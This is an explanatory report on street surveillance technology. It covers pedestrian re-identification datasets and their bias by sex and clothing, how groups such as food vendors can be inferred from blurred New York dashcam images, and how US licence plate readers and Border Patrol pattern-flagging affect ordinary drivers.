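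Fu and colleagues describe no attempt to ask the pedestrians for permission. These people did not choose to publish the videos, as the uploaders did, and few would expect software to crop out their images for training. They also had no poster to notify them, as the Duke students did.

The choice of cities and the filters also affect who appears in the pictures. Fu and colleagues call the cities the largest in the world, but their source is a ranking of innovative cities. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues note that most are in Western countries and East Asia. The filters keep a picture only if the head and upper body are visible, a hip or knee shows, and the rectangle around the person is between 1.5 and 5 times as tall as it is wide. A wheelchair user seen from the side would often fail the last test. Fu and colleagues infer ethnic diversity from the spread of cities, but checking who is covered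 would require counting the people in the pictures.

Fu and colleagues used LUPerson for self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns general features by matching altered versions of the same picture before it is used on images from particular cameras. Developers of general image models often alter the colours as well, so that the network learns to ignore them. Fu and colleagues found that this made matching worse, because the network needs the colour of clothes and bags to tell people apart. It therefore has less information to distinguish people wearing uniforms or plain black.

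Pre-training helped most where labels were scarce. With labelled pictures of only 75 people from one test set, it raised a model's overall score from 53.1% to 64.6%. *Large-Scale Pre-training for Person Re-identification with Noisy Labels* (2022) used software to follow each pedestrian from frame to frame in the same videos, and counted each track as one identity. The resulting collection, LUPerson-NL, has about 10.7 million pictures. *Generalizable Person Search on Open-world User-Generated Video Content* (2023) used part of this collection, with 10,141 identities that no human had checked, to train software that finds a given person in whole scenes.

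### Accuracy with and without labels

Researchers usually report two scores. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the first result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also depends on how high the person's other pictures rank. If a gallery contains two correct pictures and the software ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first correct picture and 2/4 at the second, and the search's score is their average, 75%. The mAP is the average score over all searches.

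Labels from one place are of limited use in another. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, tested a model trained with labels on MSMT17, a collection from 15 cameras. Its mean average precision was 66.2% on MSMT17, 50.6% on Market-1501 (from six cameras at Tsinghua University in Beijing) and 7.9% on photographs of celebrities. A city that buys a ready-made model may see a similar drop, which makes learning from its own unlabelled footage attractive.

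The table compares the method of Iqbal and colleagues with *FM-ReID* (2026), a recent supervised method. Each cell gives Rank-1 accuracy, then mAP.

| Test cameras | Labels from other cameras only | Same, plus clustering of unlabelled pictures (Iqbal and colleagues) | Labels from the test cameras' own dataset (*FM-ReID*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | 38.6% / 15.4% | 76.4% / 47.6% | 91.3% / 79.8% |
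| Market-1501 | 72.8% / 48.9% | 95.1% / 87.7% | 96.1% / 92.3% |

On Market-1501 the gap in Rank-1 accuracy has almost closed, in line with the narrowing that Asperti and colleagues described in 2025. On MSMT17, which has more varied light and weather, the unsupervised method trails by 15 points in Rank-1 accuracy and 32 in mAP. It often finds one picture of a person but misses many others, and those misses matter more to an operator trying to reconstruct a route. Part of the gap may come from the newer type of network that *FM-ReID* uses.

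### Errors by sex and clothing

These averages do not show whose pictures the software confuses. The clearest test comes from Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues, whose collection shows 1,847 people on a campus, in shops, at a mosque and during a religious procession. After training with labels on this collection, CLIP-ReID, a leading model, ranked the right person first in 68.3% of searches for men and 45.6% of searches for women.

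The collection contains 1,338 men and only 509 women, so the researchers removed men until the numbers matched and trained again. Accuracy was then 69.6% for men and 44.7% for women. With a second model the gap shrank from 25 points to 10, but only because accuracy fell for both sexes, and much further for men. Removing men does not test whether more pictures of women would help.

Clothing accounts for part of the difference. In 91 of the searches, software could locate fewer than half of the body points it looked for in the query picture. Women appeared in 74 of those pictures, but in only 83 of the 484 clear ones. Headscarves and loose garments hide the body's outline, and many of the women dress alike.

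Models trained elsewhere did much worse. When trained with labels from MSMT17, CLIP-ReID put the right person first in 19% of searches in the Iranian and Iraqi footage, compared with 61% after training on that footage. Unfamiliar cameras probably explain only some of this gap, since a model trained on Market-1501 reached 50% on MSMT17 but only 12% on the Iranian and Iraqi footage.

Few tests like this exist, and this one examined supervised models. An unsupervised method would probably have more trouble, because people who look alike also get the same pseudo-label. Convincing tests by skin tone or age are even harder to find. *CityGuard* (2026) reports small differences by race, gender, ethnicity and language for its own method, but pictures of pedestrians don't show what language someone speaks, so the group labels are doubtful.

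### Counting crowds and finding missing people

*Understanding Ethics, Privacy, and Regulations in Smart Video Surveillance for Public Safety* (Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system that would use existing public cameras to show how busy each place is, draw heat maps of movement and raise an alert when a fight breaks out. It would also match people across cameras to count visitors to the whole area. If two cameras each record 300 people and 100 people pass both, adding the figures gives 600 visitors, but matching gives the correct total of 500.

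Most of these functions do not need matching, since a single camera can measure how busy its own spot is. To protect privacy, the designers store no images and use no facial recognition. But their database assigns each person a number and lists which cameras detected them and when, which amounts to a record of their movements. Anyone who links the number to a name at one point, such as a ticket gate, can link the whole route to that name. Blurring faces would not prevent the matching. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy only marginally. Blurred images can also reveal group membership, as dashcam pictures from New York show.

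The strongest public benefit may be in emergencies. Gunma University's *Regulation of AI output*, which summarises work by the engineer Yusaku Fujii, gives the examples of finding abducted children and elderly people who have wandered off. If a person checks the software's suggestions, the correct match need not be ranked first. When Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues' annotators sorted candidates by similarity and time, they consistently found the right person among the first ten. In the benchmarks, though, the gallery always contains the person sought. If a missing child had not passed any camera, the software would still present the most similar strangers.

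Such a search also works only if the city has already recorded everyone, because nobody knows in advance who will go missing. The same archive would let an operator follow a protester or a former partner. Harvey links two companies that used the Duke data, SenseNets and SenseTime, to surveillance of Uyghurs in China.

### Amsterdam's sensor register

Amsterdam requires companies, research institutions and public bodies to report sensors they place in public space. An online map shows where each sensor is, what data it collects and how (Wray, 2022, *Cities urged to act on private sensors in public spaces*). The map lasts longer than a poster and gives residents and journalists a starting point for questions.

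The register exempts police cameras and other sensors used for investigation and public order, as well as private devices such as video doorbells, so residents cannot use it to find out about some of the most consequential cameras. It also describes equipment, and an owner can start matching people by installing new software without changing how the camera looks. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, called transparency "a step" and said that residents still needed a way to obtain their data from sensor owners. She also questioned whether crowded places need video analysis at all, since removing parking spaces would give people more room.

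### Spot audits of AI cameras

*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes Fujii's proposal for checking what leaves a camera system. A city would run its AI behind a firewall controlled by an independent body, the Recorder. Before releasing any result, the operator must declare its purpose and the cameras and times it covers. The Recorder checks the declaration against the legal rules and logs its decision in a record that is hard to alter. It cannot see the footage or the result, which protects the people filmed from another viewer.

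An operator could still lie, for example by claiming to look for a missing child while following someone else. To catch this, auditors arrive unannounced and compare what the operator declared with what it released. Fujii wants the expected penalty for misuse to exceed the expected benefit. If auditors check one release in 50 and always recognise a false declaration, the penalty must be more than 50 times what the operator gains by lying.

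Fujii and Zorz acknowledge gaps in the scheme. An operator who bypasses the firewall leaves no entry to audit, the Recorder could come under the influence of the bodies it oversees, and the system would enforce discriminatory rules like any others. An audit also comes after the release, so it can lead to an operator's punishment but cannot recall copies, which was the problem with the Duke footage. It also would not reveal that the software mismatches women more often than men unless auditors tested its accuracy.

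Under Fujii's test, the public accepts cameras only if people say they do, say so because they have benefited or suffered no harm, and have not changed their routes, speech or attendance at assemblies. His own earlier trial, with 11 cameras mounted on streetlights, does not meet this test. He informed each of the 2,218 households nearby, and their views were favourable, but he did not check whether anyone behaved differently.

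## Groups identified in New York dashcam images

Street images can reveal that a passer-by is a street vendor, a builder or a traffic officer, even if no software has matched that person from camera to camera and nobody has named them. In *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery*, Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) tested how easily such groups can be identified in 25,232,608 images of New York City from the dashcam company Nexar, which obscures people and licence plates before sharing its images.

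### Dashcams as a camera network

Drivers usually buy a dashcam to have video evidence after an accident. Nexar also collects images, stamped with a time and place, from its network of dashcams. The company, rather than the driver, decides when to take these images and how many to upload, and pedestrians have no part in the decision.

Nexar sells access to the blurred images. Cox (2025) describes two of Nexar's products in *This Company Turns Dashcams into ‘Virtual CCTV Cameras.’ Then Hackers Got In*. CityStream puts recent images on a public map and marks road signs, damaged roads and other hazards. Virtual Cam lets a customer choose a spot and scroll back through earlier images of it.

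Franchi and colleagues wrote that individual companies held around 3 trillion images in 2024. In November 2024, Nexar (2024) reported having more than 5 trillion images in 45 petabytes of footage. That is about nine kilobytes per image, so most must be frames of compressed video rather than separate photographs. By 2026 Nexar had 350,000 cameras recording over 100 million miles of driving a month. In July 2026 it agreed to merge with Nauto, which makes safety systems for vehicle fleets. Nauto (2026) expects the combined company to record more than 300 million miles a month in over 50 countries.

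Franchi and colleagues wrote software to collect New York images between 11 August 2023 and 10 January 2024, with a break in October when Nexar changed its interface. The software collected an average of 3,444 new images every 15 minutes from an area of about 350 square miles. That is about ten images per square mile, so hours may pass before a camera records a particular street corner, but over five months passing cars will probably photograph a vendor's regular pitch many times. The area is an overestimate because the researchers drew an outline around the outermost images, and the outline includes streets where no camera passed.

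Ride-hailing cars carry the cameras, so coverage follows demand for rides, according to Shapira, Franchi and Ju (2024) in *Fingerprinting New York City's Scaffolding Problem*. Neighbourhoods where few people order rides are therefore likely to be under-represented, and vendors who work there are harder to find. Nexar told the researchers that it aimed for a representative sample and replaced old images with new ones, but they could not check this and had no statistics about the drivers.

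### Searching without labels

Franchi and colleagues describe five ways to find a group in street images. One is unsupervised. As in pedestrian matching, a model turns each image, or each blurred figure cut out of an image, into an embedding, and an algorithm clusters the embeddings. A person then looks at some pictures from each cluster and names it, for instance "construction workers" for a cluster of images showing green safety vests.

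If an algorithm sorts a million blurred figures into 500 clusters, a person can label all million figures by checking ten pictures from each cluster, or 5,000 in total. The person doesn't have to decide beforehand which groups to look for, and may find one that nobody thought to protect.

The names can easily be wrong. One of the study's images shows a police traffic officer whose whole body is blurred, but who is still recognisable from the neon-green vest, black trousers and position at a junction. A clustering algorithm that relied mainly on colour might group this officer with the construction workers. It might also miss a small group altogether, as k-means missed the transport planner's minority.

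In their experiments, Franchi and colleagues combined zero-shot labelling with a smaller detector that they trained on labels they had checked. In zero-shot labelling, a general-purpose model answers a question about an image without any training for that task. The experiments did not use clustering.

### Food trucks

In the first experiment, the researchers asked Cambrian-13B, a model that takes both images and text, whether each of 560,505 randomly chosen images showed a food truck. The model took 2.3 days to process them and flagged 2,903. At that pace the full collection would have taken more than three months, so the researchers needed a faster detector.

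Two of the researchers then checked 2,000 of the positive images by hand. They counted 1,496 real food trucks and 645 mistakes, so the precision, the share of positive answers that were right, was 0.70. (The counts add up to 2,141, so some images may have been counted twice.) The mistakes included roadside dining sheds with LED signs and lorries with pictures of food on the side.

They also checked 200 images for which the model had answered no, and found food trucks in three. At that 1.5% error rate, the model missed about 8,400 images with food trucks among the 557,602 negatives. It found about 2,000, so its recall, the share of real cases it found, was only about 20%. Because this estimate rests on just three errors, the true figure could be anywhere from under 10% to over 50%. In two of the three missed images, a blurred pedestrian stood in front of the truck, so obscuring people can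 accidentally hide a vendor.

The researchers combined the 2,000 checked images with 50,000 for which Cambrian's answer was no, and used 60% of these to train the detector, 20% to tune it and 20% to test it. Training it to recognise the dining sheds and other decoys as well improved it slightly. Its average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

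That score has two weaknesses. The test contained only trucks that Cambrian had already found, which may be the easier ones. Nobody had checked the 50,000 negative images. If 1.5% of them showed a food truck, about 150 trucks in the test set were labelled as negatives, and the detector would have been marked wrong for finding them. Franchi and colleagues say that rough results were enough to demonstrate the threat, and that they did not aim for high accuracy partly because it would have meant showing sensitive images to paid annotators.

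From the whole collection, the detector produced tens of thousands of food truck sightings, each with a photograph, a place and a time. Many of these must be the same truck on different days. The researchers compared the sightings with the city's records of vending violations, and the median distance between the two was 127 feet (about 39 metres). This suggests that the detector was finding real vending spots. It also means that inspectors already knew about many of them, so the images would be most useful to the city for finding trucks in places where it had never issued a fine.

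### Delivery workers and immigrant vendors

The second experiment looked for food delivery workers, who often carry large insulated bags that stay visible when faces are blurred. Its precision was 0.70, so three in ten of the people flagged were not delivery workers. This error rate matters little for a map of where couriers gather, but an inspector who used the results to stop couriers would often stop the wrong people.

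Most of New York's street vendors are immigrants, and many work without a licence. Franchi and colleagues describe vending as a lifeline for undocumented families. A list of vendor sightings could lead to fines, the loss of the business or, for people without legal status, deportation. Vendors could once see an inspector coming and talk to them, but they don't know when a passing car has photographed them and can't withdraw the image.

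Franchi and colleagues argue that patchy enforcement gave vendors time to establish themselves and win enough local support to campaign for reform, which "perfect enforcement" would have prevented. This is a good argument against automated fines under a licensing system that vendors have been trying to change, even though unlicensed vending is against the rules and an inspector on foot may record the same truck. It is weaker where a rule protects customers, such as one on food hygiene.

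The experiments identified no individual, and the researchers did not observe any authority using dashcam images in this way. They tested two occupations whose members might face civil penalties and avoided groups at risk of criminal charges. They also used images more than a year old by the time of publication and promised to delete the trained models. Their other examples are hypothetical. In one, opponents use street images to find and disrupt protesters' meetings. In another, staffing agencies work out nurses' shifts from pictures taken outside hospitals and press them to accept badly paid work.

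Police already use another camera network to search for people by their clothing. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes a 404 Media report that US police had used Flock's roadside cameras at least hundreds of times to look for specific people. One search was for a "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". Although the officers were looking for one person, a search for an orange vest returns everyone wearing one.

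### What blurring leaves visible

Blurring was first used to protect individuals. In *Large-Scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View*, Frome and colleagues built an automatic system that sufficiently blurred more than 89% of faces and 94–96% of licence plates in their test images, so about one face in ten could stay recognisable.

Franchi and colleagues take four kinds of failure from earlier research and add a fifth.

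| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Missed object | The software leaves a face or licence plate unblurred. |
| Needless blurring | The software hides something harmless, which spoils the image but exposes nobody. |
| "Streisand effect" | The blur itself draws attention to what it covers. |
| Identification from context | The surroundings reveal who or what the blurred object is. |
| Group membership inference | The software blurs many similar objects in the same way, so an algorithm can cluster them. |

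Better detection fixes only the first two, because the others can occur even when the software covers everything it was meant to. In one of the study's images, blurred rectangles cover every pedestrian completely, but the scene is still plainly a farmers' market. Larger blurs would hide more but would make the images less useful.

Blurring also protects only the copies that a company shares. In September 2025 Cox reported that a hacker had broken into Nexar's storage, which held more than 130 terabytes of data, including original recordings and GPS data. Every camera contained a digital key meant for uploading its own footage, but the key also gave access to everyone else's. Nexar fixed the fault after Cox contacted the company. Cox told the radio station KJZZ that another security researcher had warned Nexar roughly a week before the report (*A hacker accessed Nexar dash camera videos*,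 2025).

The hacker also used the location of a blurred image on Nexar's public map to find the driver's original, unblurred video in the stolen data. The image was taken on the road to the headquarters of the CIA, the US foreign intelligence agency. Nothing in it identified the driver, but the location made it likely that the driver worked there or was visiting.

### The interests of a group

Data protection law mostly protects identifiable people, and a picture of a blurred courier may identify nobody. Under the theory of group privacy, a group can still be wronged. The philosopher Anton Vedder argued in 1999 that data mining leads organisations to judge people by their group's characteristics instead of their own. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) define group privacy as a group's collective ability to control information about itself. The New York experiments put a narrower kind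 at risk, which Loi and Christen call inferential privacy. It concerns what others can infer about people who share a feature.

Groups differ in whether they could defend such an interest. Franchi and colleagues divide the groups visible in street images into four types.

| Type | What members share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organised | A purpose or set of values | Protesters, congregations |
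| Role-based | A job or social function | Nurses, police officers, schoolchildren |
| Spatial | A place, for a short time | People waiting for a train |
| Attribute-based | A personal characteristic | Older people, ethnic groups, wheelchair users |

A congregation has leaders who can complain on its behalf, but people at a crossing have only the crossing in common and would not recognise themselves as a group if an advertiser targeted them. Members of a group invented by an algorithm would find this even harder, because they do not know that the group exists.

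Critics of group privacy can therefore ask who belongs to the group, who may speak for it and which court would hear its claim. Members may also disagree. Some food truck owners advertise their location, while an unlicensed vendor nearby would rather keep theirs private, and a collective right to control information would have to favour one of them. Van der Sloot himself points out that privacy rights have historically belonged to individuals.

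One reply is to protect people without giving the group a right. Asgarinia (2024) proposes a principle of protecting the vulnerable. A regulator applying it could forbid a company to sell the police a map of vending locations because of the harm the map would foreseeably do, without first settling who counts as a vendor or waiting for vendors to organise. Someone would still have to decide which people are vulnerable, but courts and legislators have much more practice at that kind of judgement than at deciding who owns a group's information.

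### Contextual integrity

Franchi and colleagues base their analysis on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the study, set out in 2004. The theory treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, meaning that information moves as people would expect in the setting where it arose. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to share that information with a specialist, but sharing it with the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine.

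To judge an information flow, an analyst specifies who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it is shared. Changing one of these can make an acceptable flow harmful. Franchi and colleagues start with a case they consider appropriate, in which university researchers give health authorities a broad picture of where food vendors work.

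| Element | Appropriate version | Change that makes it doubtful or harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Health authority | Police |
| Information | Broad patterns of vending | Vendors' movements in real time |
| Conditions | A duty to serve public health | Release to anyone, without restrictions |

The five elements do not include anonymity, so even a perfectly blurred image can reach the wrong recipient. The theory also does not require every vendor's consent. That makes it more practical than a consent rule for street images, because a car passes hundreds of people whom nobody could ask.

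The difficulty is establishing what people expect. Anyone can look at a food truck, and *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, notes that people typically tolerate recording more in public than in private or sensitive places. But a vendor who tolerates a glance or a snapshot may not accept a searchable archive of their working days. Expectations may also shift as cameras spread, until the norm permits whatever companies already do. Franchi and colleagues fear this for public space as a whole, because people may stop protesting, worshipping or trading where a record of it could be sold.

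They recommend measuring expectations with vignette studies, which describe invented situations to participants and vary one detail at a time, such as whether a health department or the police receives the images. These would show which changes people object to, but the answers would depend on how well participants understood the technology. In the KIT sensor study, participants' concern depended heavily on what they thought a device could reveal, so a vignette would have to explain that software can find couriers even after blurring.

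### Research uses and safeguards

Street images can benefit the public. Dashcams can track the number of people on a pavement every 15 minutes, whereas Google Street View returns to a street too rarely to record short-term change. City planners can use these counts to time traffic lights or add buses where queues form. Shapira, Franchi and Ju used dashcam images to map New York's scaffolding over time. In *Towards Instrumented Fingerprinting of Urban Traffic*, Franchi, Dey and Ju propose using such images to study the traffic conditions that affect how people behave on the road.

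Franchi and colleagues reject removing every trace of people because it would undermine these uses. However, removing people would barely affect a map of scaffolding or potholes, while a study of crowded crossings would lose its subject. A supplier could therefore provide images without people by default and require a justification for images that include them.

The hardest case Franchi and colleagues describe is a charity that studies how homeless encampments move so that crisis teams can offer help. The charity needs to locate a vulnerable group, and the same map would help a city clear the camps. They accept such uses only where the purpose clearly benefits the public, access and use stay within agreed limits, the images reveal no more than necessary, and the people affected have a say. The last condition will be the most difficult to meet for people who move often and have little contact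 with officials.

Franchi and colleagues also want universities to set up bodies that approve the use of street images. Ethics boards generally review research that deals directly with human subjects, and one had exempted earlier dashcam research on where police were deployed. The new bodies would not cover Nexar's commercial customers. For those customers, Franchi and colleagues propose that suppliers share images only for specified purposes after a risk assessment, and that a central database record each agreement so outsiders can see who received images and why. The database would not stop a customer from passing images on, and copies of the Duke footage were still in use years after its withdrawal.

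Their fourth recommendation is software that assesses what an image reveals in context, instead of blurring fixed types of object. Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*. It uses fixed rules for clear cases and passes indirect clues to several cooperating AI models, which check details such as whether an object is on private or public property. An image generator then replaces whatever they select. The system runs on the operator's own computers, records the reasons for its decisions and sends failures to a person for review.

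This addresses identification from context better than blurring does. But the system looks for information that could identify a person, and a food truck on a public street may reveal an unlicensed vendor without identifying anyone. To protect vendors, a developer would have to make the software treat food trucks as sensitive, which would also remove them from the health authority's map.

### Nexar's position since the study

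Nexar supported the research and gave the team access to its data. When Cox asked about privacy in 2025, its co-founder Bruno Fernandez-Ruiz replied that strict rules prevented customers from obtaining personally identifiable information. The 2026 announcement of the Nauto merger included a similar promise of "full privacy protection" through anonymised data. Both statements concern the privacy of individuals, and the images Franchi and colleagues used already met that standard.

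Nexar also relies on drivers' consent. The company describes sharing as opt-in, but Fernandez-Ruiz told Cox that it is opt-in or opt-out depending on the jurisdiction. Three drivers Cox interviewed did not know that Nexar published their images on a map. Drivers also cannot consent on behalf of the people their dashcams record.

The list of customers is most relevant to the vendors. A document from the hack listed the New York police among organisations that had had access to Virtual Cam. The police said they had no contract or formal relationship with Nexar and had bought no data from it, but did not answer when Cox asked about an informal relationship. Nexar says police need a subpoena to obtain a driver's data, but a search for food trucks would need only the blurred images that Nexar offers to customers.

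The Next Web's *Flock pitched turning 350,000 Uber and Lyft drivers* describes another company's proposal to use the network for policing. In a presentation to the office of Georgia's attorney general, Flock proposed using Nexar dashcams in about 350,000 ride-hailing and delivery vehicles to read the licence plates of passing cars. 404 Media obtained the presentation and reported on it in August 2026. Flock said the deal was never carried out.

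## License plate readers and travel patterns in the United States

License plate readers record plates, which Nexar blurs. A camera, usually beside a road or at a junction, photographs each passing vehicle, and software converts the plate image into text. Flock Safety, which runs the largest network in the United States, also logs each vehicle's make, model, colour and distinguishing features, with the date, time and place. This description comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that campaigns against the technology.

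### From single cameras to journeys

A license plate identifies a car, so an operator can follow it without any clustering, whereas software that matches pedestrians has to guess whether two pictures show the same person. Suppose a camera records a plate at 7:50 near a housing estate, a second camera records it at 8:05 beside a clinic, and a third at 8:30 near an office. Each record reveals little by itself, but sorting them by plate and time shows the morning's journey, and a month of mornings shows a routine. The link fails when the software misreads a plate. Software that read each character correctly 99% of the time would misread about 7% of seven-character plates.

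The plate identifies the vehicle, but no label states whether a journey was a commute, a school run or a smuggling trip.

License plate readers compare the plate of each passing car with hotlists of vehicles that police are looking for. Many agencies use the FBI's lists, which include stolen vehicles, missing persons and suspected terrorists. According to EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), one list used across the country targets immigrants on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

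Police can also search past records without a plate number. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, police had a description of a grey Nissan with Florida plates. They searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras, found that the car had passed 14 times since 1 December and read its plate (Gioino, 2026, *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup facing growing backlash against surveillance capitalism*).

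Gioino reports that Flock has cameras in more than 5,000 communities across 49 states. Police departments can pool their records, and 75% of Flock's police customers share theirs nationally, according to the ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group. An officer in a small town can therefore search records from far outside it. In May 2025, authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had had a self-administered abortion. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that the county sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death.

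### The Border Patrol's search for suspicious journeys

The US Border Patrol uses plate records to pick out journeys that look suspicious, even when it isn't looking for a particular car. Tau and Burke (2025) revealed how the programme works in an Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. They interviewed eight former government officials with direct knowledge of the programme and reviewed thousands of pages of court and government documents. The data came from four sources.

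| Source | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| The Border Patrol's own readers | The agency often hides them in traffic barrels and drums. They cover the southern border and routes near Canada, and reach the Phoenix and Detroit areas. |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | The Border Patrol has access to this agency's nationwide network. |
| Private companies | The Border Patrol received authority to use commercial systems in 2020. For a time it had access to at least 1,600 Flock readers in 22 states. |
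| Local police | Federal grants pay for readers, some of which the Border Patrol connects to its own systems. |

The Border Patrol usually works within 100 miles of a border, but one of its cameras near Phoenix stood more than 120 miles from Mexico. When its parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), obtained authority for the camera programme in 2017, it said it would remove hidden cameras once an investigation ended. In October 2025 an Associated Press photographer visited sites named in more than two dozen Arizona permit applications and found most of the hidden equipment still there.

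An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Former officials said the agency used plate data to establish "patterns of life", then looked for abnormal routes, including ones that seemed to avoid checkpoints. Drivers attracted attention by using back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region. Agents examine the flagged vehicles and may ask local police to stop one. The officer then finds a traffic offence to justify the stop, so the driver does not learn about the tip. Agents and police call this a "whisper stop".

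In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the border, went to a business meeting with a colleague and drove home. Sheriff's deputies in Bexar County stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, held him for more than an hour and searched his car, but found nothing. Joel Babb, the deputy who made the stop, said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers took this as an admission that most of the department's searches turn up nothing.

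In February 2025, after a Border Patrol request, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Gutierrez Lugo drove for a company that carries belongings to families in Mexico. A search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers in Latino communities who usually pay in cash. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the money and the truck. The employer estimated his legal costs at $20,000.

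CBP replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under a strict policy framework, federal law and constitutional protections. It declined to describe specific operations, citing national security.

Nobody outside the agency knows how many drivers the programme has affected or how often it is right. A former agent in California said that once he had learned which patterns to look for, he found contraband in 85% of his stops. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. Neither gave a count of stops that others could check.

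### What the agency has not disclosed

Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. The agency has not published the algorithm's thresholds or error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system uses unsupervised learning.

At least three designs would fit the description. Agents could have written rules by hand, such as flagging any car that reaches the border region and leaves within a day. One former official compared the system to a more sophisticated version of agents' own hunches, which suggests this design. A model could also have learned from past drug seizures, but its data would have covered only cars that agents had chosen to search, so it would tend to repeat their choices. Finally, the system could be an unsupervised anomaly detector.

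A stop based on an anomaly score is much harder for a driver to challenge than one based on a written rule. A court can ask whether the rule is reasonable, but the score shows only that the journey was rare.

### Why ordinary drivers look unusual

A simple anomaly detector describes each journey by a few features, such as its route, hour and length, and estimates how often each occurs. Suppose one car in 50 passing a certain camera turns onto a county road instead of staying on the highway, and one in 40 passes between two and four in the morning. If the detector treats these features as independent, it expects one car in 2,000 to do both. If the operator has set it to flag anything rarer than one in 1,000, it will send an alert about such a car.

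A nurse who lives off the county road and works nights makes this journey after every shift. The detector's estimate is wrong for that nurse, whose home and working hours mean that the two features always occur together. Shift workers, cleaners and delivery drivers all travel at hours when most people do not.

Ordinary travel by families with relatives on both sides of the border can also look suspicious, because the detector compares each driver with the majority. An overnight trip from Houston to the border may be rare among all Houston drivers but common among those whose parents live near the border. Gutierrez Lugo's route from South Carolina to Brownsville existed because immigrant communities wanted to send parcels home.

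A detector could compare each car with its own past rather than with other cars, so a nurse with an unusual schedule would stop looking strange after a few weeks. This requires keeping records of everyone's movements for longer. With only 30 days of records, a family that visits its grandparents every Christmas appears to be making the trip for the first time each year. Reducing false alarms for people with unusual lives therefore conflicts with protecting everyone by deleting records quickly.

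An unusual travel pattern is also weak evidence of crime. Smugglers have good reason to choose busy roads and normal hours. Few drivers are smugglers, so even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people.

### Where cameras stand

Camera placement affects how often a driver appears in the database. Suppose two drivers each make ten trips a week, one along a road with a single camera and the other along a road with six. After 30 days the database holds about 43 records of the first driver and 257 of the second. If most people living along the second road belong to one ethnic group, that group will be over-represented even if its members drive just as everyone else does.

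The extra records make the second driver more likely to be stopped by mistake. If both drivers' plates are wrongly on a hotlist, and officers are close enough to act on one alert in 20, the first driver has a 5% chance of being stopped on each trip and the second has about a 26% chance. The second driver is also more likely to appear when police search for a common type of car near a crime scene. If police then place new cameras where the old ones produced the most alerts, the gap between the two drivers will widen.

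The density of license plate readers varies greatly between places. Ridgeland, a small city in Mississippi, has more than 50 cameras, or about one for every 500 residents, according to EFF. San Jose, California, has nearly 500, according to a 404 Media report reposted on Poliverso, or about one for every 2,000 residents. People without cars barely appear in the records, so the records are less useful for finding a missing person who left on foot.

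An audit of whether license plate readers cover some racial or income groups more than others would need traffic counts and camera locations, but the Border Patrol keeps the locations of its readers secret. Michigan hid the exact locations in the permits it released to the Associated Press, and Customs and Border Protection told cities and counties in Arizona and Texas to withhold records.

A citizens' oversight committee in Oak Park, Illinois, reviewed 25 traffic stops that Flock alerts had triggered in the first ten months and found that ten (40%) were errors, according to Fuck Flock, an anonymous campaign site hostile to Flock. Most often, police had returned a stolen car to its owner but the state database still listed it as stolen, so a correctly read plate could still lead police to stop the wrong person. Some owners faced officers with drawn guns, and Black drivers and passengers made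 up the overwhelming majority of those wrongly stopped. Ten errors reported by a hostile source cannot establish a national pattern or show whether camera placement caused the racial disparity.

### What police search for

Flock asks officers to enter a reason or case number for each search, and campaigners and journalists have obtained the logs through public records requests. *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People* (Biddle, 2026) reports that police searched the cameras of a single Illinois town more than 1,200 times in loitering investigations. The count measures searches rather than people, and it can include searches by distant departments because a national search appears in the log of every town that shares its data. It still shows that police have used a tool sold for serious crime to investigate loitering.

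School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 license plate searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether families lived in the school district. According to EFF, these made up over half of all their searches, and some covered more than 5,800 networks. The district, which has about 6,000 pupils, defended the practice as a way to stop residency fraud. EFF also found that 26 agencies had run searches over noise complaints and several had run them for employment checks.

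Some searches singled out groups. EFF found that more than 80 agencies had searched using stereotyping terms for Romani people between June 2024 and October 2025, often without mentioning a crime. EFF also reviewed 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies and found that over 50 agencies had searched in connection with protests. EFF says that some targeted known activist groups. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that the searches for people by clothing that Schneier described sometimes also included the target's race.

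The reasons recorded in the search logs can be misleading or uninformative. A police department in North Carolina told EFF that an entry reading "Employment Background" was a poor choice of words, and that the search concerned a possible breach of a protective order. The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism's *Virginia Police Search Vehicle Surveillance Data 24/7. 'Why?' Isn't Always Clear* examined 200,000 searches from July to October 2025 and found more than 1,800 whose only justification was a variation on "suspicious". That is under 1%, but many others gave just an abbreviation such as "inv".

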